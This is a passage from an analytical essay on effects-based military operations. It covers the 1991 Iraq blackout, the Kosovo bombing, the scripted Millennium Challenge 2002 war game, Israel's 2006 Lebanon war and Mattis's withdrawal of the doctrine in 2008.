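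The U.S. Air Force survey did not dispute that these people had died, but it denied that the bombing was the only or even the main cause. Saddam's government gave Baghdad and party officials priority, and it refused the UN's conditions for selling oil to buy food and medicine. The coalition's planners had assumed that Saddam would soon lose power after a defeat, and that their countries could then help a new government restore electricity quickly. Their prediction was wrong. Saddam stayed in power and the sanctions remained, so the loss of electricity that they had expected to be temporary became a lasting one.

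The survey defended the planners by saying critics demanded "an impossible degree of predictive foresight" about second-order effects. That is a reasonable defence of people working under wartime pressure, but it is awkward for EBO, which requires planners to choose targets by predicting such effects. The link between electricity and water was not hard to see, since Deptula's notes for 19 January recorded that Baghdad's water had gone off with its electricity, but nobody predicted the politics that would keep the water off.

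### Seventy-eight days over Serbia

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with an Albanian majority, many of whom wanted independence. In early 1999 Slobodan Milosevic, the president of Yugoslavia, refused to sign the Rambouillet Agreement, which would have put a NATO-led force in the province and sharply reduced Serbia's forces there. NATO began bombing on 24 March. Many allied leaders expected Milosevic to give in after a few days, but he didn't accept their terms until 3 June, and the bombing lasted 78 days.

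*The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer, 2001), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, gives the most detailed explanation. In this account, Milosevic had his own mistaken model of his opponents. He expected the bombing to be short, and he thought civilian deaths and captured pilots would divide NATO if it went on. He also expected that driving Albanians out of Kosovo would make the bombing look counterproductive. His forces pushed some 700,000 refugees into Albania and Macedonia, but this made NATO's governments more determined and their terms harder.

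The bombing did little to Serbia's ground forces, although the great majority of the weapons were used against military targets. The army had dispersed before the first raid, and it hid its equipment with camouflage and in underground shelters and civilian buildings. Because it faced no ground attack, it did not need to gather in large formations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Balkan Air War* described how units could scatter single tanks and trucks and hide them under trees. The army could still expel civilians, which NATO had set out to stop.

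Fixed infrastructure was again much more vulnerable. NATO dropped bombs that spread conductive fibres across power lines, and the first such attack cut about 70% of Serbia's electricity. Raids also destroyed bridges, factories and fuel plants, and estimates of the repair bill ran to tens of billions of dollars.

### Why Milosevic settled

Hosmer concluded that damage to infrastructure, and the fear of more, mattered most in Milosevic's decision to accept the terms. After about a month of bombing, the public's defiance began to turn into exhaustion, which made it safer for Milosevic to make concessions that might have driven him from power in March. His associates were losing factories and wanted the bombing to stop. He later testified that he accepted the terms because he expected much heavier bombing if he refused.

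This is good evidence for a behavioural effect, but the effect seems to have depended on Milosevic misjudging NATO, however good the planners' model of the power grid may have been. Serbian leaders believed that NATO was already attacking civilians on purpose and was ready to destroy the country's entire infrastructure, while NATO's commanders were complaining that their governments would not let them bomb enough. Hosmer thought the war might have lasted longer if the Serbs had known how constrained the commanders felt.

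A second explanation is that Milosevic feared an invasion. By Western estimates, NATO would need two or three months to assemble the troops, and its members had not agreed to invade. Hosmer therefore treated invasion as a lesser worry for Milosevic. It may have mattered more to the Russian government, which apparently believed that an invasion was coming and had told him so.

The third explanation is that Russia, which had been Serbia's most important supporter, changed its position. President Boris Yeltsin did not want a longer war to ruin relations with the West, and he eventually endorsed NATO's main demands. His envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, and the president of Finland presented the terms in Belgrade on 2 June, and Milosevic accepted them the next day. Prospect's *Why Milosevic cracked* suggested instead that Russia and Serbia were attempting a double-cross, in which Russian troops would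 occupy north-eastern Kosovo and keep it for Serbia. The plan, if there was one, failed when Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania refused to let Russian transport aircraft fly over them.

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, argued in the Belfer Center's *International Security* that Milosevic's strategy was to split NATO and that he settled once it was clear that he could not. On this view, Milosevic also gained something by holding out. The final terms kept NATO troops out of the rest of Yugoslavia and dropped the suggestion of a referendum on Kosovo's future, though in other respects they were harsher than the terms proposed at Rambouillet.

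People also disagree about whether a better air campaign would have worked sooner. RAND's *Operation Allied Force*, a summary of Benjamin Lambeth's longer study, described the air offensive as crucial to the outcome but a suboptimal use of air power, prolonged by strategic and operational deficiencies. General Michael Short, who ran the air war, said he would have "gone for the head of the snake on the first night" and turned off the lights in Belgrade. Hosmer was less sure that heavier early bombing would have worked sooner, because Russia needed time to change its position and Milosevic needed time to discover that NATO would not split. Very heavy bombing at the start might also have convinced Milosevic that he had little left to lose.

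### One surrender and several causes

Hosmer had no access to authoritative Serbian documents and called any conclusions about Milosevic's reasons "somewhat speculative". Better archives would help, but there is a further difficulty, which a simplified example makes clear. Suppose that three pressures were acting on Milosevic by June: the bombing of infrastructure, Russia's change of position and the threat of invasion. Here are four invented rules for how he might have responded to them:

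| Rule | All three pressures | Bombing alone | Russia alone | Russia and invasion threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing is enough | Settles | Settles | Holds out | Holds out |
| Russia is enough | Settles | Settles only if Russia turns | Settles | Settles |
| Any two are enough | Settles | Holds out | Holds out | Settles |
| All three are necessary | Settles | Holds out | Holds out | Holds out |

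We have observed only the first column of results, and all four rules predict it correctly. The timing provides a little more evidence. Ten weeks of bombing without Russian pressure did not produce a settlement, which counts against the idea that a short campaign was enough. But the bombing was getting heavier and the damage was accumulating, so bombing alone might still have succeeded in the autumn. The pressures also affected one another. Fear of an invasion helped to change Russia's position, which in turn made the threat of unlimited bombing more believable. It may therefore make no sense to ask how much each pressure contributed to the result.

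Comparing several wars is one way around this. Hosmer listed six, from Japan in 1945 to Serbia, in which air attacks or the threat of them helped to end the fighting. In each, he argued, the enemy's leaders faced stalemate or defeat on the battlefield, did not expect better terms, could not stop the bombing and thought that future damage would be worse for them than the concessions. These conditions are plausible, but all six wars ended in a settlement. To find out how reliably the conditions lead to a settlement, a researcher would also need to study cases in which they were present but the leader refused to settle.

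Iraq's leader lost most of his country's electricity for over a month and did not do what the planners had hoped. This rules out the strongest version of the behavioural prediction, but it does not show that blackouts never help to persuade anyone. The differences between the rules in the table matter for choosing targets in the next war. If the attacker had aircraft but no Russian envoy and no army near the border, the same strikes would succeed under the first rule and fail under the other three.

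## Millennium Challenge 2002: a war game against an opponent who adapted

The organisers of a war game can stop it and start again, whereas nobody can rerun the war over Kosovo to find out which pressure moved Milosevic. The player playing the enemy can also explain afterwards what he did and why. In the summer of 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command used a very large war game to test EBO and its database on the adversary, ONA. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force. He attacked first and, in the simulation, sank much of the American fleet within minutes. The organisers restored most of the ships and soon afterwards took over directing his forces.

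Van Riper (2002) set out his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* on 12 August, three days before the exercise ended. Nate Jones, then at an organisation that seeks the release of government records, requested the secret report in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later (National Security Archive, 2024). Van Riper was an angry participant who had doubted the new concepts before the game began, so his judgements need checking. On the main question, however, the command agreed with him in its final report that the outcome had been scripted.

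### What the game was meant to test

Congress ordered the exercise, which ran from 24 July to 15 August and cost $250 million. About 13,500 people took part, some in the field with real ships and aircraft and the rest at computers. Engineers joined 42 simulations, which the services had built for their own purposes, into one system.

The command wanted to know whether American forces could carry out "rapid decisive operations", campaigns meant to end a conflict in weeks rather than the months it had previously taken. In *Millennium Challenge 2002*, Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, stated the hypothesis that the force of 2007 could do this against a determined enemy if its headquarters used ONA to understand that enemy and EBO to act on the understanding. Myers also wrote that EBO would disrupt the enemy's ability to adapt "in any way other than the desired outcome". This amounted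 to a claim that the command could handle an enemy who adapted, so it was fair to test it against an opponent who would try to.

The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. A weak government in a country resembling Iraq or Iran had lost control of a general in the south, who held some disputed islands and sheltered terrorist groups. By convention, the Americans were Blue and the enemy was Red. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a Blue team of 350, and Van Riper played the rogue general with a team of 90. A separate control group ran the simulations, ruled on the results of each action and could intervene.

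*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reports that General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, chose Van Riper because he was a "devious sort of guy". Van Riper had reason to be wary because, in the command's previous big game, Unified Vision 2001, the controllers had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then reported to Congress that the game had corroborated effects-based operations. When Van Riper complained, the organisers promised him free play the next time, and just before the 2002 game Kernan told reporters that the opposing force "has the ability to win here".

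### Ambiguity, denial of access and asymmetry

Van Riper built his plan on three ideas. The first was ambiguity, which meant hiding how the people on his side were related to one another. Blue was not meant to know whether the general was defying his country's Supreme Leader or secretly obeying him. Van Riper and the former ambassador who played the Supreme Leader even concealed their plans from each other. Terrorists, pirates and a fishing company also had their own aims, so destroying the general's army would not stop them. All this made it very hard to draw an accurate map of nodes and links, which has to show who answers to whom.

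Denial of access meant keeping American forces out of the region or inflicting losses on them as they arrived. Van Riper wanted to lay mines, fire missiles at American ships from unidentified merchant vessels and attack the transport aircraft bringing troops. The controllers did not allow him to interfere during the seventeen days before play began, because Blue could not have changed its orders in that time. American ships therefore started the game already inside the Gulf, where they had avoided the mines but were within reach of all of Van Riper's forces on the coast.

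He used "asymmetry" to mean fighting with things the Americans did not have or did not expect. Chemical weapons were the most important, but he also had small boats, miniature submarines and captured freighters.

Van Riper planned Red's communications around Blue's known ability to intercept radio, mobile phone and satellite calls. Red used electronic links only for routine traffic and for tactical messages that could not wait. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers used flashing lights instead of the radio calls that aircraft normally make while taxiing for take-off. Van Riper also relied on officers who had known each other for years and could act on a general statement of his intent. Red's forces could mount a coordinated attack with almost as little traffic as the stationary Iraqi army had needed in 1991.

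### The strike on the fleet

Blue's diplomacy convinced Van Riper that an attack was coming. On 23 July he received a copy of a note warning that American forces would use all necessary means around the islands. A second document gave him until 27 July to meet eight demands, the last of which was surrender. He tried twice to open talks, without success. The US government had also recently announced that it would strike threatening countries pre-emptively, and he concluded that Blue was about to do so.

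On 26 July he rehearsed his attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft, keeping them over land, and saw no American reaction. Early the next morning a second group of amphibious ships came through the straits, and he "saw no option except to strike Blue first".

Van Riper's forces fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives attacked the fleet. There were too many targets for the ships' radar and missile defences. Zenko reports that 19 ships sank, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Bell admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy". Van Riper thought the attack took "five, maybe ten minutes".

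Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, also gives 19, but counts of the ships differ. OODA Loop put the whole fleet at 16 warships and amphibious vessels, perhaps leaving out supply ships. The number sunk also depended on who assessed the missile damage. Van Riper's assessor, a retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare, judged that the losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and listed as fully operational several vessels that the assessor had judged out of action.

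Van Riper wrote that the controllers had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". By his account, they chose the figure of four to suit the schedule, so it is very weak evidence of what the missiles would have done.

### What the database contained

Blue had information about both the strike and Red's communications. On 15 July, analysts assessing Red's military, one of the six systems ONA covered, noted that Red aircraft were practising in groups over water. They judged this consistent with training to make missiles from the surface and the air reach a "high value unit" of the US fleet almost simultaneously. Van Riper carried out almost exactly this kind of attack twelve days later.

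The ONA database also described Red's couriers, light signals and loose style of command, and the controllers raised the subject again in material they wrote during the exercise. Van Riper saw no sign that Blue's headquarters acted on this information. Blue kept relying on its usual technical countermeasures.

Van Riper's best example concerns the control group's intelligence cell, whose staff wrote the reports that Blue's collectors would have produced. They used a computer model to work out how Blue's attacks would affect Red's communications. They assumed that once certain nodes were lost, Red's officers would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could tap. It took several detailed briefings to persuade them otherwise. He called this assumption *mirror-imaging*, which means expecting an opponent to respond as you would.

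This mistake differs from the one over ball bearings in 1943. The bombing planners had treated the enemy's behaviour as more or less fixed, whereas the intelligence cell predicted a response to the attack, but it was the response Americans would have made. This made the attack look better than it was, because cutting the radio links also seemed to produce calls to intercept. More data would not have helped, since the right data was already in the database. Somebody had to use it when predicting what Red would do next. The mistake persisted even in the control group, whose job included deciding what Blue would learn.

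The command's own officers acknowledged the failure to warn at a press briefing on 17 September, recorded in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, said that ONA was supposed to let the staff "see all, know all", and that "obviously, it failed". Cash, who could watch both sides, had known the attack was coming and could see that Blue's staff had "absolutely no idea". Bell apparently did have an idea from talking almost continuously with the other commanders, and felt that his staff's advice did not match it.

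Cash put some of the blame on the difficulty of joining separate intelligence systems and some on the staff's old planning habits. Two years earlier he had imagined EBO as putting a problem into a "smart box" and collecting courses of action from the other side. By September 2002 he thought it depended much more on discussion and judgement, and he regretted that the command had promoted ONA as a source of complete knowledge.

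A defender of the doctrine could reply that Blue hardly tried it. Van Riper saw a refusal to negotiate, a few crude leaflets and broadcasts, and widespread bombing with no obvious focus on key nodes. The controllers told him afterwards that Blue had run many information operations whose products never reached his team. Cash added that Blue had gone after the general's rich supporters and oil revenue, and had deprived him of much of his backing. If that is right, Van Riper's view from Red's side was incomplete, and the non-military effects existed mainly in the controllers' rulings, because some of them never reached the opponent they were supposed to influence.

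### Flaws in the simulation

Kernan argued that the fleet was in an unrealistic position when Van Riper attacked. The real ships taking part had to stay in designated training lanes close to the American coast. When the simulation matched its ships to the real ones, the simulated fleet jumped from beyond the horizon to just off Red's shore, and Van Riper struck at about that time. The Navy protested that it never fights that way.

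The Navy's model of the ships' automatic defences assumed open sea. In a Gulf full of civilian traffic, the simulated defences started attacking commercial craft, so the controllers switched them off. Kernan could not say how many of the losses this explained.

Van Riper himself reported a third flaw. Because of the way engineers had linked the simulations, Blue could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval expert later removed every hit by an air-launched missile. This correction assumed that Blue would have stopped all of those missiles, yet it reduced the losses by only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. But it dealt with only one of the three flaws. To find out how the fleet would have done from over the horizon with its defences working, the organisers would have had to run the attack again.

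Errors in the simulation may therefore have contributed to Van Riper's victory, much as errors in a world model can raise an optimiser's score. The comparison is an inference, and there is little sign that he based his plan on the errors. He had rehearsed the strike beforehand, and filters on his team's computers hid Blue's true positions.

Other errors favoured Blue. It had weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007, such as an airborne laser. By Van Riper's count, it also fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than it would have had, even if the first batch of 50 had arrived a year early. He did not want anyone to draw conclusions from Blue's success at missile defence.

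Cash knew about the modelling problems but did not think they excused the staff. Even if the ships' position explained why so many sank, the headquarters had ONA and still took no precautions.

### How free play ended

The case for refloating the ships was practical, and Kernan told Zenko that he "didn't have a lot of choice". Real troops were waiting at Fort Bragg, Fort Irwin and off San Diego to carry out the landing, which could not go ahead without a fleet. The large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because the military needed them for actual operations, and the field exercises had to fit into about seventeen days. Congress had also required live forces as well as simulation.

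Restarting a game after a disaster is also a normal way to learn from it. Bell's team applied the lessons of the first attack and fended off later ones. If the controllers had refloated the ships and then let Van Riper carry on, they could have tested EBO against him again.

The controllers had already restricted Red in smaller ways. For example, Red could not start any significant attack at night, because there were too few staff to run the simulation around the clock. The controllers rewrote this rule on 28 July and again on 29 July, and the last version let Blue, but not Red, start fights on land at night.

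On 29 July the exercise director began giving orders on operational matters to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Blue had not weakened Red's defences enough for the landing, and the real troops could not wait. That afternoon Red's air-defence units received a message ordering them to switch on their radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If the strikes failed to destroy them, the controllers would turn them off. Zenko adds that the controllers forbade Red to shoot at Blue's troop transports. Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders, gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

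His report lists what happened after that. Some of the interventions were:

| Date | Situation in the game | What the controllers did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Van Riper intends to use nerve agent if Blue invades the mainland | Refuse, because it does not fit his character |
| 1 August | The chief of staff asks to use chemical weapons | Refuse, because Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise |
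| 5 August | Blue cannot gather enough force to take four defended islands | Tell Red to script a surrender on two of them |
| 5 to 9 August | Blue cannot find Red's general, whose position has been in the simulation since 1 August | Script his location each day until a planned raid kills him |

The refusal of 29 July was based on the general's "persona", a description of how he thought and behaved. Kernan had made the same complaint about Van Riper's play, telling him that the opposing force "would never have done what you did". A persona has a legitimate use, since an American general who knows every weakness of American forces may be much more dangerous than the man he is pretending to be. Kernan also said that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things", which a real enemy would not. But a persona is a model of the adversary, and if the controllers reject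 whatever departs from it, the opponent can do only what they have already thought of. Van Riper also disputed what this persona allowed, since he read it as plainly including the use of chemical weapons against an invasion.

ONA got the credit for at least one of the scripted successes. Early in the game Blue planned a special-forces raid on a terrorist group and the fishing company, and Bell cited it in a review on 1 August as a sign that ONA worked. According to Van Riper, the information for the raid had come directly from a special-forces cell in the control group, and staff connected it to the ONA database only afterwards. At the September briefing, Cash apparently described the same operation, telling reporters that ONA had led a commander to go after a few individuals with a small force.

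The Pentagon denied that anyone had fixed the result. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said, "I absolutely believe that it was not rigged." U.S. Joint Forces Command's final report ran to 752 pages, and the public did not see it for roughly a decade. In the opening summary, the command called the exercise a "major milestone" and its most realistic assessment of the concepts so far. Jones found that the report described the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful". But the command conceded later in the report, as quoted by Zenko, that it had constrained Red's free play until "the end state was scripted", and that this "ensured a blue team operational victory".

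### What a result shows when the evaluator can overrule the opponent

People sometimes have to overrule a simulation because it makes mistakes. The expert who struck out the air-launched missiles did so to correct a flaw and accepted whatever total resulted, whereas the controllers who counted four lost ships started from the total they needed.

The difference matters because a win is evidence for a doctrine only if a bad doctrine would have been less likely to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Blue would win a free game 80% of the time if EBO and ONA worked and 30% of the time if they did not. An observer who starts out undecided, at 50%, and then sees Blue win should become about 73% confident that they work. Now suppose that the controllers reverse some of Blue's defeats:

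| Defeats the controllers reverse | Blue wins if the concepts work | Blue wins if they do not | Confidence after a Blue win |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Half | 90% | 65% | 58% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If the controllers reverse every defeat, the observer learns nothing from the victory. Someone who hears only about the victory will still raise their estimate to 73%, so it mattered that the details of the reversals stayed out of public view for so long.

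The United States was not the first country to cancel losses in a war game. *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2002) compares Millennium Challenge with a Japanese game in which several of Japan's carriers sank. The umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the battle. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle, at Midway in 1942.

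A scripted exercise can still test anything that does not depend on the enemy. Bell's staff learned, for example, that a commander could stay in touch with 400 planners from an aircraft. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2003), which advises the Secretary of Defense, heard short presentations on the results and sorted them into stronger and weaker ones. The stronger results were mostly about ways of organising and connecting headquarters, including the software for sharing information. The weaker ones were about EBO and ONA, information operations, and moving forces into a defended region. Testing any of these requires an opponent who is free to respond, though the task force did not give that as its reason. It saw "real substance" in EBO but was not convinced that the exercise had taught much new about how to carry it out. Members "had trouble grasping the 'what' in ONA".

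The most useful evidence about EBO and ONA comes from before 29 July, when Van Riper was still making his own decisions. It shows that a staff using ONA can miss an attack that its own analysts have described. That is a serious failure, but one attack in a flawed simulation cannot show that EBO would fail in general. The interventions are also evidence, because the controllers would not have needed to arrange a surrender on two islands if Blue had been able to take all four.

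Kernan accepted part of this. He put forward two of the exercise's four main concepts for approval and held back the other two, EBO and ONA. He wanted systems that would let commanders "predict with certainty" what they were going to do and how. He still expected EBO to become the way the whole American military fought, but said it "ain't ready yet".

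## Lebanon in 2006 and the withdrawal of the doctrine in 2008

General Kernan thought in 2002 that EBO was not ready for use. Four years later Israel's armed forces wrote a version of it into their doctrine. Within three months they were at war with Hezbollah, a Lebanese militia and political party that Iran and Syria had armed. The war lasted 34 days, and Hezbollah fired rockets into Israel until the end. When General James Mattis withdrew EBO from Joint Forces Command in 2008, he cited this war as his main example of the harm it could do.

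### What Israel expected from air strikes

*We Were Caught Unprepared* (Matthews, 2008) describes an Israeli doctrine that combined American EBO with Systemic Operational Design, a planning method that borrowed its vocabulary from French philosophy, literary theory and architecture. Brigadier General Shimon Naveh, who invented the method, said it was "not intended for ordinary mortals". Israeli supporters of EBO believed that accurate air strikes on critical military systems could completely immobilise an enemy, with little or no help from ground forces. Dan Halutz, the first air force officer to command all of Israel's forces, signed the doctrine in April 2006.

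On 12 July, Hezbollah fighters crossed the border, killed three Israeli soldiers and captured two others. The Israelis already had two plans for fighting Hezbollah. Under these, aircraft would bomb for two or three days while the reserves assembled, and the government could then either stop or send the reserves in to drive Hezbollah north of the Litani river. Halutz adopted the bombing but rejected the invasion.

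He wanted to hit Hezbollah's rockets, headquarters and leaders, along with some "symbolic" Lebanese targets, hard enough that it would leave southern Lebanon and disarm, rather than to destroy its forces. Israeli officials reportedly told Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, that NATO had taken about 70 days in Kosovo and that they would need 35. But Milosevic had also lost Russia's support and had some reason to fear an invasion. Much of what Israel could destroy from the air belonged to the Lebanese state, which was too weak to force Hezbollah to comply.

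### An enemy with few critical nodes

Hezbollah had spent six years preparing for this kind of attack. Its leaders believed that Israelis would no longer accept heavy casualties, so they expected Israel to rely on aircraft and artillery. They stored some 12,000 rockets in villages, concrete caves and underground bunkers. One team set up the launcher and left, a second brought the rocket, and a third prepared it for firing, often with a timer. The crews aimed to finish in under 28 seconds, and many travelled by bicycle.

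Hezbollah's fighters worked in small, largely independent cells. They had nearly 600 bunkers for weapons and ammunition, but each unit could use only three, and no commander knew where all the bunkers were. Hezbollah also built decoy bunkers in full view of Israeli drones, and it turned Israeli agents and had them report positions that did not exist. Ron Tira, an Israeli air force campaign planner, told Matthews that Hezbollah had expected Israel to look for its critical strategic assets and had got rid of them.

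Deptula's method works best when many crews depend on one centre, as Red's missile batteries did in the invented case. If a hundred crews work independently, destroying ten leaves the other ninety able to fire. More accurate intelligence would have helped Israel find more crews, but the crews had no shared centre for Israel to find.

Hezbollah had adapted to Israel's way of fighting before Halutz made his plan, whereas the German bearing industry adapted mostly after it was bombed. Israeli officers knew some of this. *A Misapplied and Overextended Example* (Henriksen, 2012) reports that the air force had pointed out before the war that it could not operate effectively against short-range rockets.

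### Rockets and raids

On the first night, Israeli aircraft destroyed 54 launchers for long-range rockets, and Halutz told the prime minister, Ehud Olmert, "We've won the war." Three days later, long-range rockets killed eight people in Haifa. Israeli intelligence had warned on 14 July that the bombing would bring diminishing returns within days and would not reduce the fire below 100 rockets a day. After ten days the air force had used most of its guided munitions, and Israel had to ask the United States for more.

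Halutz still did not want an invasion. From 17 July he allowed raids by battalions and brigades, which he hoped would create a "consciousness of victory" among Israelis and a "cognitive perception of defeat" in Hezbollah. One target was Bint Jbeil, where Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, had given a victory speech when Israel withdrew from Lebanon in 2000. Halutz told the northern commander to take the town with a single battalion. The commander replied that the old quarter alone had more than 5,000 houses. Nine soldiers died in the fighting on 26 July, and the army never fully secured the town.

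Capturing Bint Jbeil was a proxy for making Hezbollah feel beaten, which nobody could measure. One Israeli officer called the raids "risk without reward", and they did nothing to reduce the number of rockets Hezbollah fired, which anyone could count.

By 5 August, about 10,000 Israeli soldiers were facing some 3,000 Hezbollah fighters in southern Lebanon and had advanced no more than four miles. On 11 August the UN Security Council agreed on terms for a ceasefire. Olmert sent the army towards the Litani although he knew the war would be over in days. The Jerusalem Post's *The Winograd C'ttee* reports that 33 of the 117 soldiers killed in the war died in this last offensive. Hezbollah fired 250 rockets in the closing hours, bringing the total to nearly 4,000.

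### Orders that officers could not interpret

The new doctrine ran to 170 pages, and Tira said that many experienced officers did not understand more than half of it. Israeli commanders were used to orders about what to occupy and what to blow up. Now they might be ordered to make the enemy "incoherent" or to "achieve standoff domination of the theatre". Tira said they did not know what to do and could not judge how well they were doing it.

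The commander of Division 91 wrote his battle orders in this language. Investigators found after the war that his brigade commanders had not properly understood their missions. Some orders had no time limit, and some changed every hour. One battalion stayed in the same place for several days. When its commander received an order to advance, he was confused and failed to carry it out.

### How much of this EBO caused

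The army would probably have struggled under any doctrine. Its soldiers had spent six years policing the West Bank and Gaza, and some tank crews had gone years without training in their tanks. In the last days of the war, Hezbollah ambushed a column of 24 tanks in a valley and hit 11 of them, and none of the crews used their smoke screens. The general in charge of the reserve armoured division had spent most of his career as a marine commando and had never trained with tanks.

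But some of the poor training resulted from the same faith in air power. Tira said the army had deliberately stopped training senior commanders to handle large formations, because the doctrine's writers saw no use for any formation bigger than a brigade. A reservist who fought in one of the neglected tank units wrote in Middle East Forum's *Reflections on the Second Lebanon War, 10 Years On* that planners had expected to fight future wars from the air with a few specialists on the ground, and had moved money away from the reserves. The blame is therefore hard to divide neatly between doctrine and training.

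Kober's *The Israel defense forces in the second Lebanon war* gives nine explanations for the army's performance. They include a late realisation that this was a war, sensitivity to casualties, years of policing, centralised supply, poor generals and inexperienced politicians. Only one comes close to EBO, and it covers a wider set of ideas about how precise weapons and computers had transformed war.

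The Winograd Commission (2008), which investigated the war for the Israeli government, put more weight on indecision. It thought Israel could have struck a short, hard blow and stopped, or occupied southern Lebanon for a time and cleared out Hezbollah's positions. The government and the generals took weeks to choose between these options, and did not prepare the forces for a large invasion until August. The commissioners criticised a "baseless hope" among some senior officers and politicians that air power could decide the war, but their English summary does not mention EBO.

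Henriksen concluded that Lebanon was a bad test of EBO because Israel's leaders had never decided what they wanted to achieve. Giora Eiland, who headed Israel's National Security Council until shortly before the war, told him, "EBO was not the problem." Halutz denied that Israel had adopted the American concept, though he admitted to using parts of it. RAND recorded that he lost his post after the war, so he had a personal interest in the question.

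Henriksen is right that this war is not grounds for condemning EBO, which is supposed to begin with a clearly chosen effect. Even Matthews, who criticised EBO much more harshly, wrote that the results did not call for "an indictment of EBO per se", only for ground forces to go with it. Still, Halutz acted on a definite but wrong prediction about how Hezbollah would respond to bombing.

A more modest prediction may have come true. Halutz told Henriksen that he had wanted to make Hezbollah "think 10 times" before it attacked again, and Nasrallah admitted after the war that capturing the soldiers had been a terrible mistake. But planners can call almost any war a success if they can decide after the fighting which effect they were seeking.

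### What Mattis objected to

Mattis, a Marine, took over Joint Forces Command in November 2007. The following August he told it to stop using, sponsoring or exporting EBO, ONA and SoSA immediately. Mattis, in *USJFCOM Commander’s Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, listed nine objections, which he attributed to the Army, the Marine Corps and other observers. They fall under three headings:

| Subject | Objections to EBO |
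|---|---|
| Prediction | It assumes more predictability than anyone can achieve. It cannot correctly anticipate the reactions of complex systems such as leaderships and societies. It discounts passion, imagination and willpower. |
| Knowledge of the enemy | It calls for more knowledge than anyone can obtain. |
| Command | It is too prescriptive and overengineered. It encourages headquarters to centralise and micromanage. Staffs lead it, not commanders. It fails to give subordinates clear and timely direction. Its terms are confusing. |

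Better intelligence could in principle answer the objection that planners know too little, but it would not make the enemy's decisions predictable. If an Israeli planner had known the position of every Hezbollah bunker in July 2006, the bombing would have been much more accurate, but the planner would still have had to guess whether Nasrallah would give in. Mattis thought that an enemy's free will made most aspects of war unpredictable, however good the technology.

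Five of the nine objections are about command, and a better model of the enemy would not resolve any of them. It might make micromanagement worse, because a headquarters that trusts its model has less reason to leave decisions to anyone else.

Some of Mattis's evidence on command is weaker than it looks. He quoted Tira's complaint about incomprehensible terminology as a criticism of EBO, but Tira was describing a doctrine that mixed EBO with Naveh's method and blurred the line between them. Tira did say, however, that even the air force officers who planned effects-based campaigns could not understand the document's definition of one.

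Mattis also overstated the case against prediction. He wrote that every operating environment has an infinite number of variables, so it is "not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome of an action". Taken literally, that claim would rule out planning an ambush or blowing up a bridge. But he made an exception for closed systems such as power grids, roads and railways, where he kept nodal analysis (working out which parts of a system the rest depend on) for choosing targets. He also kept regular assessment of progress and the study of an enemy's society and politics, and credited EBO with making officers think harder about the consequences of their actions.

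The exception fits Iraq in 1991, when planners predicted the blackout much better than they predicted Saddam's behaviour. But a power grid is closed only until people start to repair it or find ways to do without it. German bearing production might also have looked like a closed system in 1943. Planners using nodal analysis may forecast tonight's blackout well but the electricity supply in three months poorly, so whether a system counts as closed depends partly on how far ahead they are planning.

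### Orders that leave the method open

Mattis wanted commanders to return to mission-type orders, in which they state a task and its purpose and let subordinates decide how to carry it out.

In the invented case of Red's northern province, a detailed order might tell a squadron to destroy the substation. A mission-type order might tell an air commander to stop the batteries from firing on relief flights for ten days, so that supplies can get through. If the batteries keep firing after the power fails, the squadron has still carried out its order, but the air commander has not and can try something else without waiting for headquarters to revise its map.

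A rough calculation shows why this might help. The original plan had three steps, each with an 80% chance of success, so it worked 51% of the time. Suppose subordinates notice when a step has failed and can try once more, again with an 80% chance of success. Each step then works 96% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8), and the whole plan works 88% of the time. If poor training or equipment cuts the chance of success on the second attempt to 20%, the plan works only 59% of the time. If nobody notices the failures, nobody tries again, and the plan still works 51% of the time.

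The remedy therefore assumes that subordinates understand the purpose, can see what is happening, have the skill and equipment to improvise, and are willing to act without permission. Van Riper could count on much of this in Millennium Challenge because his officers had known each other for years. Many Israeli officers in 2006 were so badly trained that more freedom would not have helped them. Even when the remedy works, units acting on their own initiative may become poorly coordinated, a risk accepted in the Army's manual, as quoted in Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009).

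Israel's vague orders also left the method open. "Create a perception of defeat" is a statement of intent, but a brigade commander cannot tell whether it has happened, and so cannot notice a failure and try something else. A statement of intent is useful only if it describes a result that people on the spot can recognise.

### Whether the idea was wrong or badly used

Van Riper had campaigned against EBO for years and was delighted with Mattis's decision. Small Wars Journal's *And the EBO beat (debate) goes on* (2008) quotes his article "There Was No Baby in the Bathwater", which calls EBO a "vacuous concept" that had undermined military thought and planning. Justin Kelly and David Kilcullen had made a more theoretical case against EBO in 2004. They argued, in a passage that Mattis quotes, that chaos makes war a complex adaptive system, one whose parts keep changing in response to each other,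 so planners cannot treat it as a closed system or expect it to settle into equilibrium. They thought EBO's aims were laudable but might not be achievable, particularly on land.

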